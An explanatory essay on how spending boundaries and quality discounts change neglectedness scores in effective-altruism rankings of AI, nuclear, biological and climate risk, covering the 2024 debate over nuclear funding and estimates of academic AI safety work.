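# How spending on AI, nuclear, biological and climate risk is counted and compared

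## What neglectedness means and where a spending count draws its boundary

Researchers who study global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could kill a large part of humanity or cripple civilisation, usually include advanced artificial intelligence, nuclear war, severe pandemics and climate change. Governments, companies and charitable foundations spend very different sums on each. Many people deciding where to give money or spend a career count low spending in a problem's favour and call the problem neglected. AI risk tends to rank high on this measure and climate change low. But the spending figures used to rank them don't all cover the same things. Some include only foundation grants, while others include whole government budgets or all private investment in an industry.

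The test comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the movement's discussion site, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a research project that grew into the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good solving a problem would do, and tractability is how readily extra effort produces progress on it. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives, which is a sign of how much good extra resources would do.

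Neglectedness can be a sign that good opportunities remain, because people tend to take the best ones first. *Want to do good?*, part of a guide by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares this to picking fruit from a tree, where the first pickers take the lowest fruit and later ones have to work harder. The sign can also mislead, since other funders may have had good reasons to stay away. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and attracts little direct research, partly because many scientists think the problem is too hard. A crowded field can also still hold good opportunities. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes the foundation's shift over the past decade towards importance and away from neglectedness and tractability, and the foundation will enter a crowded field if the stakes are high enough.

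### From a spending figure to value per dollar

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the test into a formula in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses his version and renames the first two terms scale and solvability:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{scale}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}}}_{\text{solvability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

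The percentages cancel because the denominator of each fraction matches the numerator of the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that solving each 1% of a disease adds 10,000 years of healthy life, and that a 1% rise in resources would solve 0.02% of the disease. If funders now spend $50 million a year on it, one extra dollar raises resources by 0.000002%. Multiplying the three terms gives 0.0004 healthy years per dollar, or one healthy year for $2,500.

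Now suppose the calculation missed $450 million of relevant spending, so the true total is $500 million. If the other two terms stay the same, a healthy year costs $25,000. The third term depends only on current spending, because an extra dollar added to a total of R dollars is a proportional increase of 1/R. Any error in R therefore changes the estimated cost by the same proportion.

Assuming diminishing returns gives the same result. If the total good done grows with the logarithm of resources, each doubling of money buys the same amount of progress, and the slope of the curve at any point is scale times solvability divided by resources. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* derives the formula this way, with neglectedness defined as one over the resources spent. The logarithmic curve also lets 80,000 Hours define solvability by a doubling of effort, which is easier to picture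 than a 1% rise. The two definitions differ only by a constant that is the same for every problem.

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt explains why returns might follow a logarithm by imagining a field made up of many separate problems. Their difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and is unrelated to how much their solutions are worth. There are then about as many problems that cost around $10 million as problems that cost around $1 million. Solving the harder batch takes ten times the money and yields about the same benefit, so each tenfold (or twofold) increase in resources brings a similar gain. He tested the idea on a toy field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, with people working on all of them at once. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the return on further effort fell by a factor of about 1.4, whereas a logarithmic curve would have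 halved it. He warns that the approximation is weakest at the beginning and end of a field, which is a reason for care with young fields. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have since proposed replacing neglectedness with leverage, a broader term that also handles constant or increasing returns.

### What a miscount does to a score

Spending on different problems varies so widely that 80,000 Hours scores each term on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten. Adding the scores does the work of multiplying the terms. The guideline for neglectedness, most of which dates from 2017, runs from 0 to 12:

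| Direct annual spending | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|
| $100,000 or less | 12 |
| $1 million | 10 |
| $10 million | 8 |
| $100 million | 6 |
| $1 billion | 4 |
| $10 billion | 2 |
| $100 billion | 0 |

One worked example in the same article gives $10 billion a score of 4, which contradicts the regular steps in the table. For sums between those in the table, the score is 22 minus twice the base-10 logarithm of annual spending in dollars. The charity assumes that at least $1 million is going to any problem unless a thorough search has shown otherwise, so in practice few problems should score above 10.

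A problem that receives $1 billion a year scores 4 for neglectedness. If a count finds only $100 million of that money, the problem scores 6 and looks ten times more neglected than it is. Missing half the money adds only about 0.6 of a point. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem beats another when their total scores differ by 4 or more, and regards a gap of 3 or less as closer to a toss-up. A tenfold undercount adds 2 points, half of that 4-point gap. A hundredfold undercount creates the whole gap, as does a tenfold undercount of one problem combined with a tenfold overcount of the other.

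The guideline also has a column for full-time staff, in which 1,000 people score 6, the same as $100 million, or $100,000 a person. If each of those people costs $500,000 a year, the money column gives about 4.6. The charity advises using whichever column gives the lower score, on the ground that most of the resources lie there.

### Where the boundary can fall

Every spending figure depends on a spending boundary, the rule for which money to count. The rule combines several choices, each of which can change the figure by a factor of ten or more.

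- Who pays. Before Coefficient Giving launched a fund for the purpose in 2024, philanthropists gave about $10–15 million a year to reduce lead poisoning, a figure that leaves out anything governments and companies spent on lead.
- Stated purpose or actual effect. Few funders pay for research aimed at the causes of ageing, yet most of the progress on ageing probably comes from biomedical research that had other goals.
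- The whole threat or its catastrophic end. A seasonal flu campaign belongs in a count of money against infectious disease, and it drops out of a count of money against a pandemic that could threaten civilisation.
- Research, prevention or response. Cancer research receives over $80 billion a year and tuberculosis research $800 million, and neither sum includes the cost of treating patients.
- One country or the world. A comparison of American spending on farmed animals and on wildlife says little about the world if Americans care unusually much about one of the two.
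- One year or several. A $5 billion programme that runs for ten years adds $500 million to an annual count, and anyone who enters the headline sum by mistake takes two points off the score.
- Grants, budgets or investment. A company that borrows money to build a wind farm expects to earn it back, so the full cost appears in a count of investment and none of it in a count of grants.

The case for logarithmic returns concerns all the resources a field has ever received, because earlier money took the easier opportunities, but the 80,000 Hours table counts spending per year. If two fields each receive $1 billion a year, one for the past forty years and the other for the past two, both score 4. Yet the first has received $40 billion in total and the second $2 billion, a twentyfold difference worth about 2.6 points. An annual count therefore makes old fields look more neglected, relative to new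 ones, than a cumulative count would. How much this matters depends on whether old work keeps its value. Treaties can lapse and stockpiles can expire, but scientific results usually last.

*ITN 201*, an essay on common mistakes in estimates of this kind, treats a count limited to one country, year or type of money as a slice of a total that nobody can measure in full. Slices are unavoidable, and they do little harm when they capture a similar share of the total for each problem. On that view, comparing annual research money for malaria and diabetes is fairly safe. The comparison becomes misleading when a slice holds most of the money for one problem and little of it for the other, which is more likely when the problems differ in kind, as AI risk and climate change do.

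The boundary can shift even within a single comparison. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* compares pandemics with climate change twice. The first comparison uses philanthropic spending for both and leaves them about two points apart or less. The second compares all climate finance, whatever its motive, with money aimed at worst-case pandemics, and the gap grows to more than four points. Some of that increase may be real, but some of it comes from counting climate money by its effect and pandemic money by its purpose. For AI, the guide counts people working on alignment and control (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and limiting the damage if they do not), which matches neither measure.

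A related error is to define the problem more broadly when rating its importance than when counting the spending on it. *ITN 201* uses the example of improving how institutions make decisions. Someone might rate the importance of the cause by asking how valuable it would be if major institutions were saner, then rate its neglectedness by counting the few people who work under that label. That count leaves out everyone else who makes institutions saner, from auditors to journalists, even though the importance rating includes their work. The remedy is to choose what kind of work counts as spending, then define the problem as the part that work could solve. 80,000 Hours similarly advises assessing scale and neglectedness as a pair, and adds that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an unusually promising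 part of global health.

Widening a problem can inflate its score too. *ITN 201* gives the example of a plan to vaccinate 100 people that grows to include 100,000 more in a war zone, whom almost nobody is trying to reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold and spending hardly changes. If the estimator follows a common rule of thumb that problems seldom differ in solvability by more than a factor of 100, the plan's score rises at least tenfold, though the next dollar would still go to the same 100 people.

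### Four boundaries

Most of the spending figures that people quote for AI, nuclear, biological and climate risk are based on one of four boundaries. The table illustrates these boundaries with invented sums for asteroid impact.

| Boundary | What it counts | Asteroid example | Annual sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted philanthropy | Foundation and donor grants aimed at the catastrophic form of the risk | A grant to find asteroids large enough to end civilisation | $10 million | 8 |
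| All philanthropy | Foundation and donor grants to the whole field, whether or not they aim at catastrophe | Also grants to track asteroids that could destroy a town | $100 million | 6 |
| Dedicated total | Philanthropic, government and company money whose stated purpose is to reduce the risk | Also a space agency's asteroid survey | $1 billion | 4 |
| Broad total | All money that plausibly reduces the risk, whatever its purpose | Also general-purpose telescopes that happen to spot asteroids | $10 billion | 2 |

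The score differs by six points across the rows, a factor of a thousand, even though the danger and the actual spending are the same in each. Moving from targeted to all philanthropy adds grants that aren't aimed at catastrophe. The dedicated total adds spending by governments and companies, and the broad total adds money spent for other purposes. The broad total needs the most judgement, because someone has to decide how indirect a contribution can be and still count.

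None of the four labels specifies the country, the year or the type of activity, and a figure needs those details to be usable. Two dedicated totals for the same risk can differ tenfold because one covers a single government's research budget and the other covers research, prevention and response worldwide. A narrow boundary doesn't by itself make an estimate wrong. 80,000 Hours normally counts only money that funders consciously direct at a problem, which is fine as long as the solvability score refers to a doubling of that same money.

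## The case for counting only money aimed at catastrophe

Targeted philanthropy is the narrowest of the four boundaries, and donors have a practical reason to prefer it. Someone with $1 million to spend on preventing a large nuclear war wants to know whether others have already funded the best work of that kind. A government's budget for reactor safety, or for keeping bomb material away from terrorists, does little to answer that question.

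Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that encourages startup founders to pledge part of the proceeds from selling their companies to charity, makes this argument about nuclear philanthropy. It supposes that a terrorist nuclear attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war between the United States and Russia would kill 1 billion. If everything else is equal, preventing the war does 10,000 times as much good. Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* attributes this to the harm from a nuclear war growing faster than the size of the war. A total that includes both counter-terrorism grants and grants for avoiding a superpower war therefore combines money that may do vastly different amounts of good.

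Even within nuclear philanthropy, some highly relevant work gets very little money. Founders Pledge searched the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of grants, for "right of boom" projects, which matter after the first nuclear strike. Examples include keeping a limited war from growing, setting up hotlines and stockpiling food. Even with doubtful cases counted, these projects received at most one-thirtieth of the field's funding. James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Nuclear Policy Program, told Founders Pledge he would be surprised if the share were that high. A donor interested in escalation research would badly misjudge how crowded it is by looking at funding for the whole field, let alone at government budgets. The essay *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes the general point.

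Broad totals can also include money spent on opposing efforts. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising 80,000 Hours' method, gives the example of climate activists who campaign for nuclear power while others campaign against it. If the two campaigns cancelled each other out exactly, they would do nothing for the climate, but their spending would still raise the total and make the problem look less neglected.

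### The 2024 exchange over nuclear funding

In May 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, posted *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* on the EA Forum, summarising more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers who work on catastrophic risks. Todd (2024) wrote that opportunities to fund good work had multiplied while donors had less money. His example was nuclear security, which he said was getting almost no funding "from the community" and perhaps $30 million a year from philanthropy in total.

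Vasco Grilo, who publishes his own estimates of catastrophic risks, asked whether Todd meant that there was almost no philanthropic funding. Grilo cited an earlier 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, *Nuclear war*, which put spending at $1–10 billion a year even after discounting badly aimed money. Todd replied that he had meant funding from people in effective altruism who work on catastrophic risk. Grilo preferred to count other sources too, because their money also reduces the risk.

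Christian Ruhl, who researches nuclear risk and makes grants at Founders Pledge, then defended Todd's remark. He guessed that the $1–10 billion included non-proliferation programmes, security for fissile materials (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs), reactor safety and probably some upkeep of nuclear weapons. He thought much of this was at best loosely connected to preventing nuclear war. He compared using the total to adding up spending on AI ethics and AI capabilities and concluding that AI safety is not neglected. He also pointed out that the largest grant under "nuclear issues" in the funding index paid for storing spent nuclear fuel in Maryland.

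The comparison suits some of these items better than others. Spending on AI capabilities pays for more powerful systems and may be hazard spending, meaning money that raises the risk. The upkeep of warheads could belong in the same category. Reactor safety is closer to AI ethics, a neighbouring field with partly different aims. Non-proliferation fits the comparison poorly because, as Grilo said, nuclear war becomes more likely as more countries acquire nuclear weapons, which they need fissile materials to build. He also quoted the footnote behind the range, in which 80,000 Hours describes the money as going towards preventing nuclear war. In the same footnote, 80,000 Hours concedes that much of the money protects a single country or deals with proliferation unrelated to the worst wars.

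Ruhl and Todd also drew different boundaries around what to count. Todd's remark concerned one movement's donations, alongside a figure for all philanthropy. Ruhl wanted a more careful count that still included governments. He proposed adding up the relevant parts of the State Department's budget, its arms control bureau, Defense Department bodies such as the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and a few others. He expected a much lower number and noted that the arms control bureau had only $31.2 million in 2013. But *Nuclear weapons*, a newer profile from the charity 80,000 Hours, gives the Defense Threat Reduction Agency a budget of about $1 billion. If most of that went towards nuclear risk, Ruhl's sum would reach the bottom of the range he was disputing.

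Eight days later, in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, Todd (2024) urged donors to replace money that a large foundation had withdrawn. Grilo repeated his objection, and Todd added a passage accepting that a full account of neglectedness should cover all resources. He wrote that nuclear security still seemed about as neglected as biological risk on that basis. He maintained that the philanthropic total mattered in its own right, because only philanthropists can fund certain work, such as lobbying or policy proposals that shouldn't come from a particular government.

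### The direct-effort rule

When it is unclear whether money is relevant to a problem, 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, the work of groups that consciously focus on that problem. It leaves out indirect effort, which comes from people who have other motives or work on a neighbouring problem. This produces something close to a dedicated total. The rule applies whoever pays, so it includes a government office that works to prevent nuclear war and does not justify counting philanthropy alone.

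80,000 Hours defends the rule on practical grounds, because indirect effort is hard to measure and the usefulness of each part is even harder to judge. The charity also argues that leaving out indirect effort does no harm, because the solvability score corrects for it. If companies or researchers in nearby fields have already tried many promising approaches, doubling the direct effort will solve less of the problem, so the estimator should lower the solvability score. Estimators could instead weight every contribution by how well it is aimed when scoring both neglectedness and solvability, which should lead to roughly the same answer.

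The correction requires a solvability score tied to a specific sum of money. 80,000 Hours once scored solvability qualitatively, but if the score is based on doubling resources, the estimator must specify which resources.

Suppose relevant spending on some risk is $10 billion a year, and doubling it would remove 10% of the risk. An extra $1 million increases spending by 0.01%, so it removes 0.001% of the risk. If someone counts only the $100 million aimed directly at catastrophe but keeps the 10% figure, the same $1 million is a 1% increase and seems to remove 0.1% of the risk, which is a hundred times too much.

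The error comes from reusing the 10% figure, which described the effect of doubling the full $10 billion. Doubling the small sum adds $100 million, or 1% of the full total. If that money does as much good per dollar as the rest, it removes 0.1% of the risk. An extra $1 million is 1% of the small sum, so it removes 1% of that 0.1%, or 0.001% of the risk, the same as before.

80,000 Hours gives a solvability score of 8 when a doubling would solve the whole problem, and takes off two points for each tenfold drop in that share. In points, the example looks like this:

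| Spending counted | Risk removed by doubling it | Risk removed by an extra $1 million | Neglectedness | Solvability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | 0.001% | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| $100 million | 0.1% | 0.001% | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| $100 million, with the 10% carried over | 10% | 0.1% | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The mismatch adds four points, which is enough by itself to make 80,000 Hours reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another. These calculations assume that risk falls in proportion to the money added. If returns were logarithmic instead, the extra $1 million would remove about 0.0014% of the risk, which differs little from the proportional estimate compared with a hundredfold error.

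*Against neglectedness* uses the same cancellation to attack the whole method. The percentage increase in resources appears in both a numerator and a denominator, so the essay compares it to the number of dragons in Westeros, which anyone could insert in both places without changing the result. This criticism goes too far, because people may find it easier to judge what a doubling of resources would achieve than what a single dollar would. But the cancellation does mean that a low spending figure proves nothing without an estimate of solvability for the same money. The essay also points out that if nobody works on a problem, any spending is an infinite percentage increase and the solvability term is undefined. A narrow enough boundary can produce that result for almost any problem.

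In practice, solvability scores can easily fail to reflect this cancellation. An estimator who knows little about a problem may use the rule of thumb that solvability seldom varies by more than a factor of 100. If a narrower boundary cuts the spending figure a thousandfold, a solvability score within that range can't fall enough to compensate. In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, someone replying for 80,000 Hours accepted that conceptual problems with the framework probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but didn't think they reversed the order.

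It can be hard to tell which spending total an estimator had in mind. Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* cites 80,000 Hours for a figure of $9 million devoted to AI risk and for a judgement that doubling the funding would cut the risk by 1%. Together, these imply that another $9 million a year would cut the risk by 1%. The two figures are formally consistent, because 80,000 Hours defines solvability by a doubling of direct effort. But if the person who chose the 1% was picturing a doubling of all useful work, and that work cost $90 million, the combined score is two points too high.

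### How much better targeted money has to be

Counting only the $100 million and keeping the 10% would be correct if doubling the $100 million did as much as doubling the whole $10 billion, so that doubling the other $9.9 billion achieved nothing. Ruhl's AI comparison comes close to this case, since few people expect extra spending on capabilities to make AI safer.

A smaller advantage justifies a smaller bonus. If a targeted dollar does ten times as much as any other dollar, and the effects of the two kinds of money add up, the $9.9 billion does as much as $990 million of targeted money. The $100 million then accounts for about 9% of the combined effect. If doubling the full total still removes 10% of the risk, doubling the $100 million alone removes about 0.9%. The table repeats the calculation for other advantages under the same assumption.

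| Value of a targeted dollar | Risk removed by doubling the $100 million | Risk removed by an extra $1 million | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as any other dollar | 0.1% | 0.001% | 8 |
| 10 times any other dollar | 0.9% | 0.009% | 9.9 |
| 100 times any other dollar | 5% | 0.05% | 11.4 |
| Other dollars achieve nothing | 10% | 0.1% | 12 |

Grilo objects to how narrow counting gets from this table to a spending figure. Leaving money out of the total gives it a weight of zero, which is already a judgement about its effectiveness. He argued against weighting spending by cost-effectiveness at this stage, because the exercise is supposed to find cost-effectiveness. He put total nuclear spending at about $4 billion a year, the mean of a distribution he fitted to the $1–10 billion range, and philanthropy at $47 million, or 1.16% of the total. Counting only the philanthropy, while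 keeping a solvability figure meant for all the spending, would overstate the value of an extra dollar 86-fold if a philanthropic dollar did only as much good as any other. The overstatement would be smaller if it did more good.

### The evidence for a large advantage

Some advocates assume the advantage. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* calls the areas that philanthropic organisations work on "plausibly more cost-effective" but gives no estimate. It also infers from low philanthropic spending that good opportunities probably remain. In *Nuclear safety/security*, a 2023 forum discussion, a colleague of Ruhl's defended the view that many good nuclear grants were going unfunded, but gave no figure for what they would achieve.

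80,000 Hours offers a theoretical reason to expect an advantage, which is that other people may neglect a problem because they don't value solving it. On this argument, someone who cares about an outcome a hundred times as much as the average person should expect to have about a hundred times the impact by working on it, judged by their own values. The charity believes that society greatly undervalues future generations, who would lose most from a collapse of civilisation. Founders Pledge similarly notes that independent analysts can consider the wellbeing of all humanity, while military planners consider the American national interest. But governments don't want a nuclear war either, so their values overlap with a donor's far more here than on, say, the welfare of people in the distant future.

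The 10,000-fold figure from Founders Pledge is more specific, but it depends on "all else equal". It compares the deaths in two invented scenarios and assumes that a dollar reduces the chance of each by the same amount. If a dollar lowered the chance of a terrorist attack 1,000 times as much as it lowered the chance of all-out war, only a tenfold advantage would remain. Founders Pledge stresses that experts can't rigorously compare the effects of specific projects, because the world has almost no experience of nuclear war. The figure also doesn't cover nuclear philanthropy as a whole. Founders Pledge expects an emphasis on the largest wars to differ substantially from the approach of some traditional funders, so the argument supports counting targeted philanthropy but gives much less support for using Todd's $30 million.

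Founders Pledge also argues that outside researchers can correct official planning for what happens after a first strike, which secrecy, organisational culture and a focus on fighting wars may distort. Acton sees the military's interest in the subject as a reason for outsiders to work on it, since officials are easier to influence on an issue they already think about. A small grant might then improve how a much larger budget is used. But the grant's value would then depend partly on the government money, so a count that leaves out that money is an odd guide to how much the grant would achieve.

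Founders Pledge says that neglectedness alone is no reason to fund anything, and asks whether funders stay away for reasons unrelated to cost-effectiveness. It suggests several such reasons for right-of-boom work, including ideology and embarrassment. Acton told its researchers that people on the left fear making nuclear war look controllable, while people on the right fear looking like Dr Strangelove. Founders Pledge also lists the possibilities that the work is futile or dangerous, which would be good reasons to stay away if true.

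The MacArthur Foundation's departure from nuclear security, where it had been the largest philanthropic funder, raises the same question. In the comments on Todd's second post, a member of the charity analysis group SoGive said they had spoken to several experts, including some from organisations that depended on philanthropy. Most thought new donors had a great opportunity, but a minority thought MacArthur had left because it had seen too little impact for its money. Ruhl replied that the critical evaluation covered only the foundation's late programme to reduce the use of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. He understood that internal politics and shifting priorities had driven the wider withdrawal.

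Grilo tested the size of the advantage against Todd's estimate, made elsewhere, that using data to choose the best interventions in a field might raise a donor's impact 3 to 10 times compared with choosing at random. A tenfold increase would justify about two of the four extra points in the table. But the estimate applies to fields with reasonably good data, which nuclear war lacks. The best projects there might be further ahead of the average, but donors would also have more trouble recognising them.

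Ruhl has made the kind of estimate that a consistent narrow count needs. As Grilo reports it, Ruhl calculated that doubling the $32.1 million spent on nuclear risk reduction in 2021 would save lives at about $1,550 each, roughly a third of the cost at the charities that GiveWell rates highest. That is about 21,000 lives for each year of doubled spending. 80,000 Hours guesses that there is a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, which implies at least 1 million expected deaths a year. Combining the two sources is rough, but it suggests that doubling the $32.1 million would prevent at most about 2% of those deaths. If doubling Grilo's $4 billion would prevent 10%, as in the invented example, a philanthropic dollar would be up to about 25 times as effective as the average dollar in that total. Neither Ruhl nor Todd nor Grilo estimated what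 doubling the $4 billion would do.

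## The case for counting all relevant money and discounting it

Money lowers a risk through the work it pays for, whatever the payer's motive. Someone who installs AI systems in hospital radiology clinics described on the EA Forum how their team had to build extra models to catch unusual scans, because the main models become unreliable on images unlike their training data. If such a team found a general solution, AI safety researchers would no longer need to look for one, even if nobody on the team had ever worried about human extinction. The main argument for using a broad total is that once anyone has taken an easy opportunity to reduce a risk, it is no longer available to others.

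Grilo compares two hypothetical problems. Both receive little philanthropic money, but governments spend heavily on one and almost nothing on the other. All else equal, he expects the one with government money to be less pressing, though a count of philanthropy alone would show no difference between them. He accepts that the difference is smaller than the totals suggest, because foundations and governments can't always do each other's work.

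### Useful work outside the dedicated field

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 essay by Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, applies this reasoning to AI. Low estimates of the resources going into AI safety had helped convince Leech that it was the best thing to work on. One was Seb Farquhar's 2018 total of $9.09 million, which left out people who worked on auditing, transparency or control of AI systems for reasons other than AI safety. Leech came to think many academics in those areas were doing useful safety work without calling it that.

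Leech's argument depends on two overlaps. First, some research that makes AI more capable also makes current systems safer. For example, a system that breaks down when its input is slightly noisy is both less useful and less safe, so robustness research serves both aims. Second, some research on current systems will also help people control far more advanced ones. Leech gives a weak version of the second claim, in which at least some of the techniques carry over, and a very weak version, in which the research helps in some way, perhaps by persuading sceptical specialists that the problem is real.

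To estimate the size of the contribution, he started with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000. He then multiplied it by the share of their work that is relevant to long-term safety:

$$\text{relevant share} = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

Here *C* is the share of AI research that goes into capabilities, and *CS* is the share of capabilities research that also helps short-term safety. *S* is the share of AI research that goes into short-term safety, and *SL* is the share of short-term safety research that also helps long-term safety.

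With invented values of 90% for *C*, 5% for *CS*, 2% for *S* and 10% for *SL*, the relevant share is 0.65%, or 585 of 90,000 academics. Leech then applies an 80% discount, treating this neighbouring work as worth a fifth as much as work aimed directly at advanced AI. That leaves the equivalent of 117 dedicated researchers. For comparison, he counted 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and knew of 37 who worked on the subject full-time. He concluded that academics' contribution is at least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field's.

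Leech intended this as a lower bound. He left out companies and every academic discipline except computer science, and he counted university AI safety centres as part of the dedicated field. He also ignored some advantages of universities, such as their supply of senior researchers who can train newcomers.

But the result is proportional to *SL*, which nobody has measured. If *SL* is 1% instead of 10%, the 117 researchers in the example become 12. Leech acknowledges that the contribution would be close to zero if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems. Pricing academic safety research raised the same difficulty in a 2023 funding overview, where estimates ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year, with a best guess of about $1 million.

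Several readers thought the 80% discount was too small. One gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right, but guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. If 100 dedicated researchers did 70% of the valuable work, the 585 academics in the example would be worth only 43 dedicated researchers, a discount of 93%. The same reader noticed that Leech listed nine notable academic contributions from two decades, but rated two results that the dedicated field produced in 2019 alone above all nine. Leech replied that the nine were just the ones he had happened to come across.

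Another reader thought research could lose as little as 10% or as much as 98% of its usefulness when the people doing it don't know about the danger. The commenter from the radiology team agreed with Leech that companies and universities do a lot of relevant work, but judged that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions does very little to reveal how the models work. Leech had called transparency the most obvious case of overlap, so even his best example may need a steeper discount than the one he used. He later wrote that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

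Counting academic work lowers AI's neglectedness score only modestly if Leech's estimate of its size is right. If academics contribute as much as the dedicated field, the effective total doubles and AI loses about 0.6 of a point. If they contribute ten times as much, it loses about two points. Leech asked whether his estimate should change AI's priority and answered "Probably not", because the field would still be tiny next to investment in AI capabilities and highly neglected relative to its importance. The comparison with capabilities is odd in a count of neglectedness, because capabilities investment is hazard spending and does not measure how much work people have already done to reduce the danger.

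In a comment on the essay, Todd pointed out that almost every problem benefits from neighbouring work, so AI safety falls in a ranking only if it gets more outside help, relative to its size, than the problems it competes with. He expected that counting this help would narrow the gap between AI and climate change, since it makes more difference to a field that looks very small. He was less sure it would matter when comparing AI with another tiny field. Someone else observed that universities employ many scientists who study animals, but few people would call animal welfare crowded for that reason.

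Leech expects academic safety research to keep growing and perhaps to dwarf the dedicated field. 80,000 Hours allows estimators to consider such trends as well as current resources. But another commenter argued that a field branches out as it grows, so a smaller share of its work is relevant to any particular problem outside its main interests. On that view, past and future work need different discounts. General AI research may have helped safety a good deal so far but could help much less per researcher later, unless safety becomes one of the field's central concerns.

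### Where a broad count stops

Once an estimator includes work that people did for other reasons, it is hard to say where to stop. In another forum discussion, a commenter asked what principle makes AI more neglected than global development, or global development more neglected than climate change. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had operating expenses of $203 billion in 2022. Since the company is presumably keen not to end the world, the commenter suggested, someone could count all of that as AI safety spending. AI's neglectedness score would then fall from 6.6, the score for $50 million, to about −0.6. (The published scale stops at 0, so negative scores here simply extend the formula.)

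Someone replied that Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, had only a few handfuls of people working on technical safety and that total spending on AI safety was a few hundred million dollars. The commenter answered that programmers spend their working lives trying to get code to do what they want, and that this is AI safety in the widest sense. The commenter saw no reason to rule out programmers or safety researchers in advance, but didn't claim that the two groups did the same kind of work.

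The reply about safety teams is sensible, but it returns to counting money by its purpose. A supporter of broad counting can instead use Leech's method and multiply each sum by the share of it that helps. Distant work then counts for very little, and no hard cutoff is needed. But the sums being multiplied grow as the work becomes more distant. If 0.1% of Alphabet's expenses help with AI safety, the company contributes $203 million. If 1% help, it contributes about $2 billion, and the score is two points lower. Nobody has a method that could distinguish 0.1% from 1%, so the choice between them would decide the result.

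The right share could also be negative. Another of Leech's critics argued that most mainstream AI research either favours capabilities over safety or advances both about equally. Leech accepts in the notes that one more academic would probably boost capabilities more than alignment. Alphabet's expenses include the cost of building more powerful AI, so a discount that only shrinks the total could still count it as reducing risk when it increases risk.

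### Counting broadly, then discounting

The usual compromise is a quality adjustment, in which the estimator discounts a broad total because much of the money is irrelevant or poorly targeted. 80,000 Hours has made such adjustments for climate change, nuclear war and biological catastrophe.

Its original climate profile, from April 2016, estimated that governments and everyone else spent $100–1,000 billion a year on preventing climate change. The charity reduced this to an effective $10–100 billion and gave three reasons:

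- Much of the spending would have happened for other reasons.
- Much of it did not focus on the extreme risks of climate change.
- Much of it was poorly allocated.

The profile gave climate change a neglectedness score of 2, which corresponds to $10 billion, the bottom of the reduced range. The range's logarithmic midpoint, about $32 billion, would score 1, and the top would score 0.

For nuclear risk, 80,000 Hours guessed from the budgets of several American agencies and international bodies that governments spend roughly $10 billion a year. It said most of the effort goes to counter-terrorism and non-proliferation, and little to preventing the largest wars. It also cited Jeffrey Lewis, a political scientist with a background in arms control, who thinks competition between the Navy, Army and Air Force shapes American military spending far more than strategy does. The charity then adjusted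 the total for quality to about $1 billion, a figure it introduced with "Let's say".

Gregory Lewis, who wrote the charity's biological profile while at the Future of Humanity Institute, put spending "in the billions per year" and reduced it to about $1 billion with a "guesstimated quality adjustment". He said existing work often overlooks pandemics that could threaten civilisation and mostly neglects the ways they are most likely to start. The size of his discount is unclear because "billions" could mean $2 billion, which he would have halved, or $9 billion, which he would have cut to a ninth.

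The AI figures did not go through a comparable step. 80,000 Hours compares philanthropic spending on nuclear risk with "at least $50 million" of philanthropic spending on preventing an AI catastrophe. That AI figure was narrow from the start, which amounts to giving the spending it includes a weight of one and all other spending a weight of zero.

The nearest equivalent for AI is in counts of people. In 2022, 80,000 Hours made three estimates of how many technical researchers worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, and adapted Leech's academic filter for one of them. That estimate was 580, with a 90% range of 125 to 1,848, while the other two were 196 and 267. The charity combined the three and excluded indirect work. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* includes a guess at how many employees of each non-technical organisation focus on AI safety, and acknowledges that some of the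 guesses might be too high. These adjustments decide whose time is relevant. Leech's 80% is closer to a quality adjustment, but it applies only to academics outside the dedicated field.

### Testing the discounts

In a discussion with Grilo, a commenter called 80,000 Hours' older nuclear figure of $1–10 billion "entirely made up" because the charity had cited no source and hadn't tried to justify it. The commenter added that a similar figure for AI could also reach billions, since it would include the cost of officials who regulate technology and of preparing new laws.

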